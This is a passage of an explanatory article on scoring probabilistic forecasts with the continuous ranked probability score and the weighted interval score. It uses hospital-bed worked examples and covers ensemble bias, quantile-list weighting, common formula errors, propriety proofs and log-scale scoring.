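| Loss per missing bed when a bed costs 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Weight relative to the median | 0.56 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Both crowds stock the same quantiles and differ only in how much money each buyer has at stake. For hospitals the second crowd may be more realistic, since a staffed bed costs about the same everywhere but the harm of turning a patient away varies a great deal. The equal weights of the CRPS are therefore a choice, and a scorer can choose others, as the section on the tail explains. Gerding and colleagues similarly point out that the designers of the WIS chose equal weights because the result approximates the CRPS, not because the weights reflected a public health decision.

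### A yes-or-no forecast at every threshold

In its form over values, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds x. F(x) is the forecast's probability that demand will be x or less, and (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² is the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast. The uniform forecast gave a probability of 0.6 that demand would be at most 60, but demand was higher, so this threshold contributes 0.36. The forecast also gave a probability of 0.9 that demand would be at most 90, which it was, so this threshold contributes 0.01. The Brier scores have no units, and the CRPS adds them up along an axis measured in beds, so the result is in beds.

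Thresholds also make the CRPS easy to calculate by hand when a forecast has only a few possible values. The small hospital in the previous section gave a probability of 0.6 to 100 patients, 0.25 to 120 and 0.15 to 150. Suppose that 120 arrive. Between 100 and 120 the forecast's curve is at 0.6 and should be at 0, which contributes 20 × 0.36 = 7.2. Between 120 and 150 it is at 0.85 and should be at 1, which contributes 30 × 0.0225 = 0.675. The forecast's curve is correct everywhere else, so the CRPS is 7.875 beds. For counts in general, F changes only at whole numbers, so the integral becomes a sum of one Brier score per whole number. This sum is the ranked probability score, which forecasters also use for ordered categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the forecast-scoring package scoringrules, presents the CRPS as the extension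 of the ranked probability score to infinitely many categories.

This reading still involves buyers, because whether demand will exceed x matters to someone deciding whether to provide bed x, and their decision depends on their costs. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that such a person can use either the probability or the quantile. If a forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, everyone whose protection costs less than 10% of the loss from getting wet should protect themselves. Someone whose ratio is exactly 0.1 can instead look at the 0.9 quantile of rainfall and act if it is above zero. The Brier score at one threshold is twice the average charge to people whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It corresponds to one bed in the bed-by-bed sum from the proof.

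### Scoring a forecast that is a single number

If a forecaster reports only one number, the matching distribution puts probability 1 on it. Any two draws then equal that number, so the CRPS is the distance between the number and the outcome. In terms of buyers, everyone stocks the same amount, and the charge per missing or spare unit averages 1. The average CRPS of single-number forecasts is their mean absolute error, so a scorer can put them in the same table as full distributions. A forecaster who reports one number should therefore report the median.

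Laio and Tamea did this for the hourly flow of the Tanaro, a river in north-west Italy, over two weeks in November 2002 that included a major flood. They made all their forecasts with one statistical method. One forecast was the single value from the settings that had worked best on earlier data. Another was an ensemble of the values from the 100 best settings. A third was a full distribution, which added each setting's typical errors to the ensemble. They also scored the median of that distribution as a single-value forecast.

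| Forecast | CRPS one hour ahead (m³/s) | CRPS six hours ahead (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single best value | 10.1 | 41.7 |
| Median of the full distribution | 10.2 | 31.1 |
| Ensemble | 8.8 | 25.8 |
| Full distribution | 7.7 | 23.6 |

The median and the full distribution have the same centre, so the difference between their scores, about a quarter of the median's score at both horizons, is the improvement from including the forecast's uncertainty.

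### Estimating the CRPS from a sample

Many forecasts have no formula. Weather services run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the results, called the members of an ensemble, are the forecast. Many machine-learning models can likewise only produce random draws. The form with draws then gives an estimate directly. For m members x₁ to xₘ it is

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

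where the double sum runs over all pairs, in both orders, including each member paired with itself. This is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each member probability 1/m. It also equals the average quantile score when the members, sorted from smallest to largest, serve as quantiles at the levels 1/(2m), 3/(2m) and so on.

For the members 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and the outcome 80, the average distance from the outcome is 170/5 = 34. The distances between the ten pairs of members add up to 400, so the double sum, which counts each pair twice, is 800, and the score is 34 − 800/50 = 18. These members are the stocks of the five buyers above, whose average regret was also 18. The double sum is slow to compute with thousands of members, but sorting them in ascending order first avoids it. The sum over pairs is then Σ (2i − m − 1)xᵢ, which here is −40 − 60 + 0 + 140 + 360 = 400.

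If the members are independent draws from a forecast distribution F, this estimate exceeds the CRPS of F by E|X − X′|/(2m) on average. Of the m² pairs in the double sum, m pair a member with itself and have distance zero, so the estimate understates the spread of F and subtracts too little. For the planner's normal forecast, the excess is 11.3/m, or 1.1 beds with 10 members and 0.2 with 50. The same model therefore scores better on average with 50 runs than with 10.

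The bias also rewards overconfidence. Suppose that admissions follow the planner's normal distribution, and that a forecaster draws m members from a normal distribution with the right mean but a standard deviation of their own choice. With k = 1 − 1/m, the standard deviation with the best expected score is 20k/√(2 − k²), which is always below the true value of 20:

| Members | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
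| Best standard deviation to draw from | 7.6 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

The remedy is to leave out the self-pairs and divide the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², which gives the fair CRPS. Its average over independent draws from F equals the CRPS of F, and in the example the best standard deviation becomes 20 for any ensemble of two or more members. Ferro introduced the general idea in 2014. A score for ensembles is fair if the expected score is best when the members are random draws from the true distribution.

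The choice of version depends on what the scorer wants to judge. The scoringrules documentation page *Ensemble forecasts* explains that people who make decisions from a forecast have only the members to go on, so by default the package scores the members as they stand. The fair version is for judging the distribution behind them, for instance when comparing a 10-run trial of a new model with a 50-run operational one. The fair CRPS is informative only as an average over many occasions. With two members, for example, a single value is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart they are.

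The correction assumes that the members are independent draws. The members 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 are evenly spaced, which random draws seldom are. Their fair score for an outcome of 80 is 34 − 800/40 = 14, well below the 17.33 of the uniform distribution they represent. Over all outcomes from that distribution, their fair score averages 13.0, while five independent draws from it average 16.7. A forecaster can therefore get a better average score than the true distribution by coordinating the members instead of drawing them independently. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns about this condition for neural networks that correct weather ensembles, because developers train such networks on the fair CRPS.

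*WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses the uncorrected version for the same reason. Its AI weather ensemble combines several separately trained copies of the model, so the members are not independent draws from one distribution. The uncorrected score also reflects the forecasts that users receive, rather than those of a hypothetical ensemble of infinite size. The paper makes an exception for a conventional ensemble for which not all 51 members were available. According to the paper, the two versions differ little with around 50 members.

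Some evaluations of machine-learning models instead estimate the CRPS by drawing a sample, reading off its quantiles at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaging the quantile scores. For the uniform forecast and an outcome of 80, this gives 18.9 instead of 17.33 even if the nine quantiles are exact. Drawing a larger sample does not remove the error, because the average still omits the tails below 0.1 and above 0.9. The error shrinks only with more levels that cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

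## Computing the weighted interval score from a list of quantiles

Disease forecasters usually submit a list of quantiles instead of a complete curve, so nobody can compute the exact CRPS of their forecasts. The WIS averages the same quantile scores over only the levels on the list. Epidemiologists usually compute it from central prediction intervals, because most readers find "a 90% interval from 20 to 110" easier to picture than two quantiles. The WIS combines the score of each interval with the error of the median.

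### The interval score

Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of a central prediction interval, and let α be the probability outside it, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)+ + (2/α)(y − u)+,

where (l − y)+ is the distance by which the outcome falls below the interval, (y − u)+ is the distance by which it falls above, and both are zero when there is no miss. The score is therefore the width of the interval plus 2/α times the size of any miss.

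The planner's 80% interval, from 74.4 to 125.6 beds, is 51.3 beds wide. If the number of patients falls inside the interval, as 100 does, the score is 51.3. If 140 patients arrive, they exceed the upper end by 14.4, which adds a penalty of 143.7 and brings the score to 195.0.

The factor 2/α comes from the newsvendor problem. The part of the score that depends on the upper end is u + (2/α)(y − u)+, which is the cost to a buyer who stocks u beds at a price of 1 each and loses 2/α on each missing bed. That buyer's best stock is the quantile at level 1 − 1/(2/α) = 1 − α/2, which is the upper end of the true central interval. Similarly, raising the lower end l by one bed reduces the width by 1 but adds 2/α to the score whenever the outcome is below l, so raising it lowers the expected score until the probability of an outcome below l reaches α/2.

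Bracher and colleagues also point out that this is the only available proper interval score that does not change when the forecast and the outcome shift by the same amount. A team therefore gets the same score for forecasting next week's deaths as for adding the known total so far and forecasting cumulative deaths.

### The procedure, with a worked case

Suppose a small hospital's forecast consists of these five quantiles, and that an outbreak then brings 130 patients.

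| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 20 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 110 |

1. Set the median m aside and pair up the other quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0 and 1. This gives K intervals. Here K is 2: a 90% interval from 20 to 110 and a 50% interval from 40 to 65.
2. Compute the interval score of each interval and multiply it by α/2.
3. Multiply the distance between the median and the outcome by ½.
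4. Add everything up and divide by K + ½.

As a formula,

WIS = ( ½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score ) / (K + ½),

where the sum runs over the K intervals.

| Part | α | Width | Penalty | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 0.1 | 90 | 20 × 20 = 400 | 490 | 0.05 | 24.5 |
| 50% interval | 0.5 | 25 | 4 × 65 = 260 | 285 | 0.25 | 71.25 |
| Median | | | | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |

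The weighted scores add up to 135.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 54.3 patients.

Multiplying an interval's score by α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so each patient by which the outcome misses the interval counts as 1 and each patient of width counts as α/2. Width therefore counts for little in a 90% interval (0.05 per patient) and five times as much in a 50% interval (0.25 per patient).

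### Why this equals the average quantile score

The quantile score of each end of an interval is twice its quantile loss. The lower end, l, is the quantile at level α/2, and its score is α(y − l) when the outcome y is above l. The upper end, u, is the quantile at level 1 − α/2, and its score is α(u − y) when y is below u and (2 − α)(y − u) when y is above u.

If the outcome is inside the interval, the two scores add up to

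α(y − l) + α(u − y) = α(u − l),

which is α times the interval score. If the outcome is above the interval, they add up to

α(y − l) + (2 − α)(y − u) = α(u − l) + 2(y − u),

because y − l is the same as (u − l) + (y − u). This is again α times the interval score. The case below the interval is the mirror image.

The interval score multiplied by α/2 is half the sum of the quantile scores at the interval's two ends. The quantile score of the median is |y − m|, which also has weight ½ in the WIS. The sum in the formula is therefore half the total of all 2K + 1 quantile scores. Dividing this sum by K + ½, which is half of 2K + 1, gives the WIS, so the WIS is the average of the quantile scores.

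For the small hospital, that average is quick to compute:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score | 11 | 45 | 80 | 97.5 | 38 | 54.3 |

This second method is easier to program. It computes the WIS as the average regret of five buyers, each of whom loses 2 for every missing bed. Their prices per bed run from 1.9 for the buyer at level 0.05 down to 0.1 for the buyer at level 0.95. The fourth buyer, who pays 0.5 per bed and stocked 65, had the largest regret. The last buyer had even more reason to avoid a shortage but had stocked 110.

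Weights other than α/2 also give a proper score, as long as none is negative.

### Dispersion, underprediction and overprediction

The interval route has one advantage, which is that the widths and the penalties stay separate. The total of 54.3 splits into:

- **Dispersion**, the weighted widths: (0.05 × 90 + 0.25 × 25)/2.5 = 4.3.
- **Underprediction**, the penalties for outcomes above the forecast: (20 + 65 + 40)/2.5 = 50. The 40 is the median's share.
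- **Overprediction**, the penalties for outcomes below the forecast: 0.

*Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) explains that the CRPS splits in the same way. Its dispersion is the score the forecast would get if the outcome equalled the forecast's median. The rest is underprediction if the outcome is above the median and overprediction if it is below. For the planner's normal forecast and an outcome of 140 patients, the CRPS of 29.1 consists of 4.7 for dispersion and 24.4 for underprediction.

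The split helps explain why one forecaster beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared two models that forecast influenza one week ahead in the 2016/2017 FluSight season. KCDE estimates the distribution from similar past situations, and SARIMA is a standard seasonal time-series model. KCDE's average WIS was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35. Their intervals had similar widths, so almost all of SARIMA's disadvantage came from outcomes that fell outside its intervals.

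Even a perfect forecast incurs underprediction and overprediction penalties, because outcomes vary. If admissions really follow the planner's normal distribution, the WIS over the 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub averages 10.1 beds, of which 4.3 is dispersion, 2.9 underprediction and 2.9 overprediction. The two penalties need not be equal. Epidemic counts overshoot the median by more than they undershoot it on average, so a perfect forecast of them has more underprediction than overprediction. The penalty on a single day, such as the one with 130 patients, is almost no evidence of bias.

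Dispersion measures only sharpness, so the second misreading is to take a low dispersion for good calibration or a high one for bad. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) gives a different split that isolates miscalibration. It takes the expected interval score of someone who always issues the long-run quantiles of the outcome, subtracts a term for how informative the forecasts are, and adds a term for how miscalibrated they are. This split requires a series of forecasts, whereas the dispersion split works for a single one.

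### Which levels to use

The WIS equals the CRPS only in the limit of many quantile levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The lists used in practice are short, and many have unevenly spaced levels.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses 23 quantile levels, which are 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. The score weights them equally. The range above 0.925 is 7.5% of the full range but contains three of the levels, so it gets 13% of the weight. The same is true of the range below 0.075. Each of the 17 levels from 0.10 to 0.90 gets 4.3% of the weight, although it represents 5% of the range. Bracher and colleagues describe the result as slightly more weight on the tails than in the CRPS.

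The extra weight on extreme levels makes the score smaller, because when a forecast is right, the quantile scores at those levels are much lower on average than those near the median. When the planner's forecast is right, the WIS averages 10.1 beds and the CRPS averages 11.3. The difference rarely matters when all forecasters use the same list. In the scores of 26 influenza models from the 2016/2017 season, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the WIS from 23 quantiles and the CRPS.

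Tests of machine-learning forecasters usually use the nine deciles, which are the levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. GIFT-Eval is a current example. *$t_0$* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks that learn from many time series and then forecast new ones without further training. On 14 September 2026, its public leaderboard had 129 entries with results on all 97 test configurations, according to *TW3Cast* (2026). GIFT-Eval labels the result "CRPS", but the calculation differs from the CRPS in two ways.

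Averaging the quantile scores at nine levels with equal weights gives 18.89 for the uniform forecast and an outcome of 80, instead of the exact CRPS of 17.33. The nine scores are 14, 24, 30, 32, 30, 24, 14, 0 and 2, which add up to 170. The nine levels divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten slices, and the quantile score of this forecast is zero at levels 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by nine therefore gives too little weight to the low scores near the ends and too much to the higher scores in the middle.

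Dividing by ten instead gives 17.0. This is the trapezoidal rule, which joins the scores at neighbouring levels with straight lines, including the zeros at levels 0 and 1, and measures the area underneath. The result is slightly below 17.33 because the true curve lies above the lines. Dividing by ten does not always work this well. If 130 patients arrive, the outcome is outside the forecast's range and the quantile score at level 1 is 60 instead of zero. The CRPS is then 63.3, while dividing by nine gives 66.7 and dividing by ten gives 60.0.

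The second difference is the scale. GIFT-Eval adds up the quantile scores at one level over every series and time step of a dataset, divides by the sum of the absolute outcomes, and then averages over the nine levels. If the dataset contained only the outcome of 80, the published "CRPS" would be 18.89/80 = 0.236, a number without units. *Zeus* (2026) calls the same quantity the mean weighted quantile loss. It also divides each result by that of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. A CRPS of 0.5 in such a table could therefore be relative to either the size of the outcomes or the score of the seasonal naive forecast.

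When the quantile levels are unevenly spaced, each can be weighted by the share of the range from 0 to 1 that it represents. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses trapezoidal weights for levels such as 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that equal weights over-emphasise the parts of the range where the levels are dense. In the simplest version, a level's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours, with 0 and 1 counted as neighbours of the outermost levels.

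The table shows the weighted interval score of the uniform forecast for an outcome of 80, computed from several lists of quantiles. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used the 99 percentiles. M5, a competition to forecast retail sales, used the median and the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. The list of seven levels is 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95.

| List of levels | Number of levels | Equal weights | Weights by slice |
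|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles (energy competition) | 99 | 17.51 | 17.33 |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | 23 | 15.29 | 17.26 |
| Deciles (GIFT-Eval) | 9 | 18.89 | 17.00 |
| Median and four intervals (M5) | 9 | 10.32 | 16.24 |
| Median and three intervals | 7 | 12.86 | 16.55 |
| CRPS | all | 17.33 | 17.33 |

Every row uses the same forecast and outcome. The deciles and the M5 list both have nine levels, but with equal weights one score is nearly twice the other because four of the M5 levels lie within 0.025 of 0 or 1. Weighting each level by its slice of the probability range removes most of the difference.

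An uneven list with extra levels near 0.99 gives the organiser information about the tail that deciles cannot, and weighting the levels equally gives that tail more influence on the score. No list gives information about the forecast beyond its outermost levels.

### Mistakes and how they show

Several errors recur in software and published formulas. The table shows the score each one produces for the small hospital's forecast, whose correct WIS is 54.3.

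| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Factor of 2 dropped from the quantile score | 27.2 |
| Divisor K + 1 with the median's weight still ½ | 45.3 |
| Median missing, and the other four scores averaged | 47.9 |
| Quantiles at 0.75 and 0.95 swapped | 57.9 |
| Older definition: divisor K + 1 and median's weight 1 | 58.6 |
| Weight α/2 applied to the widths but not to the penalties | 332.3 |

Early versions of the paper by Bracher and colleagues treated the median as one more interval, of zero width, and divided by K + 1. This counted the median twice and made the WIS differ from the average quantile score, so they changed the definition. In the R package scoringutils, the function *wis* averages the quantile scores by default and has an option, count_median_twice, for the older version. Its documentation describes both versions as valid. The Python package scoringrules divides by K + ½ and lets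 the user change the weights. With the hub's 23 levels, the median's share is 4.3% under the current definition and 8.3% under the older one, so the two usually give similar results. With five levels, the shares are 20% and 33%.

The 2014 energy competition left out the factor of 2 in the quantile loss, which halved every score. This does not affect comparisons within the competition, but it makes comparisons with a WIS or a mean absolute error misleading.

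When a quantile regression produces crossing quantiles, such as a 0.75 quantile above the 0.95 quantile, the formulas still return an ordinary-looking total. If the two ends of one interval have crossed, its width is negative. If two quantiles on the same side of the median have crossed, as here, the 90% interval does not contain the 50% interval. Sorting the list fixes both problems and can only improve the forecaster's score. If two levels differ by d and their quantiles are out of order by e, swapping them lowers the sum of the quantile scores by 2de, whatever the outcome. In the example d is 0.2 and e is 45, so the sum falls by 18 and the average over five levels falls by 3.6, from 57.9 to 54.3. An organiser should decide before scoring whether to sort such lists or reject them.

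Software differs in how it handles missing quantiles. The documentation page *weighted interval score* from tidymodels, a collection of R packages, describes one setting that averages the scores of the remaining quantiles and another that returns no score for that forecast. Both choices can distort a comparison. When a forecast is right, the median usually has the highest (worst) expected quantile score, so a forecaster who leaves it out tends to look better under the first setting. Under the second, forecasters are no longer compared on the same days. Sometimes the omission is deliberate and harmless. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) compares ways of building intervals around the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts, and it leaves the median out because the Fund supplies it.

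**Misprinted formulas.** *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) swaps the labels of the two penalties, so an outcome below the interval counts as underprediction. This doesn't change the total, but anyone who relied on the labels would correct the model in the wrong direction. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) also swaps the labels, and its formula applies the weight α/2 only to the width. As printed, that formula gives the 332.3 in the table.

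Two WIS values computed from different lists of levels are not comparable, as the earlier table shows. The reader can't detect the mismatch from the values alone and has to check the lists. Scoring every forecaster on only the levels that all of them reported makes the values comparable.

A quick test catches several of these errors. If every quantile on the list is 100 and the outcome is 130, the forecast is a single number, so the score must equal the distance, 30. Without the factor of 2, it is 15. With five levels, the half-changed divisor gives 25, and the formula with unweighted penalties gives 312. An outcome of 70 must also score 30. If the 0.05 quantile is missing and the software averages the other four, the score is 36.8 for an outcome of 130 and 23.3 for an outcome of 70. The test does not catch a median that counts twice, since the older definition also gives 30. The hospital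 example is better for catching that error.

### Disease hubs and tests of AI forecasters

Adiga and colleagues call the WIS the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology. They forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia to test whether measurements of the virus in wastewater help. They converted every model's forecast into the 23 quantiles that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and FluSight specify. They also report a relative WIS, which hubs use to rank teams. It is based on the ratio of average WIS for each pair of models. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its ratios against all models, and its relative WIS is its relative skill divided by that of a baseline model, so values below 1 are better than the baseline. When every model forecasts the same weeks, the relative WIS equals the model's average WIS divided by the baseline's. The pairwise ratios are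 useful when teams skip weeks, provided that each ratio uses only the weeks that both teams forecast.

In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same eleven intervals and the divisor K + ½, then divide the WIS by that of a baseline that repeats the last known value. They compared a neural network that learns the equations of an epidemic with a conventional simulation of the same equations. On a simulated epidemic in which each case initially infects 1.5 others, the WIS was 0.22 times the baseline's for the network and 0.19 times for the simulation. On weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave, both did worse than the baseline, which the ratio shows directly and a WIS in deaths per week would not.

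The scale problem is harder in tests of general-purpose AI models, because one question may concern a percentage and the next a national budget. *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests how well large language models forecast quantities, collects prediction intervals and applies the interval score to the logarithms of the endpoints and the outcome. For a 90% interval from 20 to 110 and an outcome of 130, the width in natural logarithms is 1.70 and the penalty is 3.34, for a total of 5.05. If all three numbers were a thousand times larger, the ordinary interval score would rise from 490 to 490,000, but the logarithmic score would still be 5.05. The score stays proper because the logarithm is an increasing function, but the method works only for positive quantities.

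*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on questions about the following day's events, such as the level of an index. For each number, the agents give seven quantiles, which form the median and the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. With three intervals, the divisor is 3.5. The paper keeps the WIS in each question's original units and does not average it across questions. Instead, it compares each pair of systems question by question, counts which has the lower WIS more often, and fits a rating to the wins. This way, a question with answers in billions counts no more than one with answers in degrees.

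They also report a relative WIS for 23 combinations of a language model and an agent program. Their own program, Branchus, had the lowest value on two of the four language models, with 0.737 on Qwen3.8-Max against 0.871 for the next best program. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, another program scored slightly lower. MiroFlow on GPT-5.6 Sol had a relative WIS of 4.152, while the other 22 combinations lay between 0.74 and 1.11. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was within three percentage points of the best program on the same model, so the problem would not have shown up in a test without numerical questions.

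## Checking that the scores reward honest forecasts

A team that knows how an organiser will score its forecasts can look for a report that scores better than its honest one. Under the CRPS and the WIS, no report scores better than the honest one on average, where the average is taken over the team's own beliefs. This follows from the buyer's problem alone.

Every forecast F recommends the stock with the lowest expected cost under F, and the score of F is what that stock costs once the demand is known. Let S(F, G) be the expected score of F when demand follows G. The forecast G recommends the stock with the lowest expected cost under G, so S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F, which is the definition of a proper score.

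In the earlier example, a bed has a price of 1, each missing bed causes a loss of 10, and admissions follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The honest forecast leads the planner to buy 125.6 beds, at an average cost of 135.1. A normal forecast with the same standard deviation but a mean of 130 leads the planner to buy 155.6 beds, at an average cost of 155.8.

The argument holds for a cost of any shape. Gerding and colleagues use it as a recipe for new scores. They write down the loss from each decision under each outcome, find the decision that the forecast recommends, and score the forecast by the loss from that decision under the actual outcome. They call the result a Bayes scoring rule. The quantile loss fits the recipe because it is the buyer's cost divided by L, minus an amount that depends only on the demand.

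If the true distribution has the best expected score at every level, it also has the best expected average over any set of levels, including the averages that define the WIS and the CRPS. The same holds for averages over days or hospitals, and for weighted averages as long as the weights are not negative and nobody adjusts them after seeing the outcomes. This assumes that outcomes come from the distribution the forecaster believes in. The next section is about hedging when the future may differ from the past.

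### Ties under the WIS and none under the CRPS

Forecasts can still tie under a proper score. The first section showed that all forecasts with the true median tie under a score of the median alone, and the same happens with any other single quantile. Waghmare and Ziegel note that scores that reduce a distribution to a summary are typically proper but not strictly proper.

The WIS reduces a distribution to a list of quantiles. Take the small hospital's list, which has 20, 40, 50, 65 and 110 patients at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. Two forecasters, A and B, both submit it. Up to 65 patients their distributions are identical, with the probability spread evenly between neighbouring quantiles and the lowest 5% spread evenly from 0 to 20. Above 65 they differ:

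| Number of patients | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 105 | 17.8% | 2% |
| 105 to 110 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 110 to 130 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 130 to 1,110 | 0 | 4.9% |

The probability is spread evenly within each row. Forecaster A puts the chance of more than 100 patients at 9%, and B puts it at 23%. A rules out more than 130 patients, while B puts the chance of that at almost 5%. Both get the same WIS however many patients arrive. It is 54.3 if 130 arrive and much higher if 1,000 do. But their CRPS values differ, averaging 14.8 patients for A and 15.9 for B if A's distribution is the true one.

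The 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub leave less room between quantiles, but the WIS still doesn't depend on how a forecast spreads the last 1% of probability at each end. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* is among the papers that overstate the matter by calling the WIS "a strictly proper scoring rule". The WIS is strictly proper only for the listed quantiles. If the true quantile at a listed level is unique, reporting a different one worsens the expected score.

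The CRPS has no ties, and its form over values shows why. At a threshold x, the outcome is x or less with probability G(x), and the forecast then pays (1 − F(x))². Otherwise it pays F(x)². The expected charge is

G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = (F − G)² + G(1 − G),

with every curve taken at x. The last term does not involve the forecast. Adding up over all thresholds, the true distribution has an expected score of ∫ G(1 − G) dx, and any other forecast exceeds it by

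∫ (F − G)² dx.

This expected excess is zero only if the two curves coincide, so the CRPS is strictly proper. For the rival centred at 130, the excess is 11.6 beds, added to the true distribution's average score of 11.3. It would also be 11.6 if the rival were right and the planner wrong, because the squared difference between F and G is the same in either order.

The result holds only if the true distribution has a finite mean. Otherwise ∫ G(1 − G) dx is infinite, so every forecast has the same infinite expected score.

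### Intervals

Some organisers ask for a single interval instead of a list or a curve. The honest answer may then not be unique. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, take a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different intervals qualify as its central 80% interval, and all have the same expected interval score:

| Interval | Probability inside | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
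|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An organiser who checks only whether 80% of outcomes fall inside the interval would mark down a forecaster who always gave the last interval, even though that forecaster knew the distribution exactly. Interval scores are still a sound way to compare forecasters on such counts.

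The request itself can also make it impossible to reward honest answers. Suppose the organiser asks for the shortest interval that holds 80% of the probability. One distribution spreads 80% of the probability evenly from 100 to 110 beds and 20% from 120 to 150, so the honest answer is 100 to 110. A second spreads the 80% evenly from 100 to 120 and keeps the rest the same, so the honest answer is 100 to 120. In a mixture with even a tiny share of the second, the interval from 100 to 110 holds slightly less than 80%, so the honest answer is again 100 to 120. A score that rewards honesty must therefore favour 100 to 120 however small that share is. Because expected scores change smoothly with the share, 100 to 120 must still do at least as well as 100 to 110 when the share is zero. But the honest answer is then 100 to 110, which should score strictly better, so no score can reward honesty for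 both distributions and their mixtures. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no such score exists for much broader classes of distributions either. They leave open whether one exists if every distribution has a density that is positive everywhere, as mixtures of normal distributions do.

### Which scores ignore a shift of all values

There are many proper scores for central intervals, because any increasing function can be applied to the values first, and the function can differ between the two ends. Bracher and colleagues single out the interval score because it doesn't change when all values shift by the same amount. The theorem they cite, by Brehmer and Gneiting, requires slightly more than this.

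The argument starts from scores that add up a quantile score for each end of the interval, which under mild conditions are essentially all the candidates. If the outcome equals the upper end, y, the upper end's score is zero and the lower end's score is proportional to g(y) − g(l), where l is the lower end and g is an increasing function. If shifting the interval and the outcome together leaves the score unchanged, this difference can depend only on the distance between y and l, so g must be a straight line. The same argument works for the upper end.

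So a shift-invariant score must use ordinary distances, but it may still weight the two ends differently. A hospital could double the quantile loss at the upper end, and the score would still be proper and shift-invariant. The theorem yields the interval score only if the score must also be symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when all the numbers change sign. Even then, it is unique only up to a fixed factor and an added term that depends on the outcome alone. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that a requirement about units can replace the one about shifts. The score must then double when every number doubles and vary smoothly with the ends of the interval.

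The CRPS is similarly unique within a family of proper scores. Its form with draws stays proper if certain other measures of distance, such as the square root of the absolute difference, replace the absolute difference. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, within this family, only the CRPS and its multiples both stay the same when the forecast and outcome shift by the same amount and scale in proportion to the units. With the square root, switching from single beds to dozens would divide the score by about 3.5 instead of 12.

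### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

An organiser may care about relative errors instead, as in the earlier comparison of a city and a town. Applying the logarithm, or any other fixed increasing function, to both the forecast and the outcome keeps a score proper, because it only changes which quantity is being forecast. The CRPS also stays strictly proper, because an increasing function can be inverted.

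Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for scoring epidemic forecasts on a log scale, because cases grow multiplicatively. Suppose there are 100 cases now and they double each week, reaching 400 in two weeks. One forecaster expects growth by a factor of 1.5 a week and predicts 225. Another expects a factor of 2.67 and predicts 711. Both weekly factors are off by the same ratio, 4 to 3, but the errors in cases are 175 and 311. On the log scale both errors are 0.58. The ordinary scale therefore favours the forecaster who underestimates growth. A log-scale CRPS weights the squared gap at threshold x by 1/x, so a gap at 400 cases counts a quarter as much as the same gap at 100.

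"Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales" tested the effect of taking logarithms before scoring. It used forecasts of cases and deaths that seven models sent to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022 for 32 locations, after removing about 13% of the observations as data anomalies. On the ordinary scale, the two-week-ahead WIS of the Hub's combined forecast for cases rose roughly as the 0.88th power of the predicted number, so a location with ten times as many predicted cases had a WIS about 7.5 times as high. On the log scale, the fitted WIS fell from about 0.59 at a forecast of 10 cases to 0.30 at 100,000, which slightly favours large places. The models mostly kept their order for a single forecast target, but their rankings changed when scores were averaged over many targets. Overshooting after a peak raised the models' WIS most on the ordinary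 scale, while missing the start of an upswing counted for more on the log scale. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

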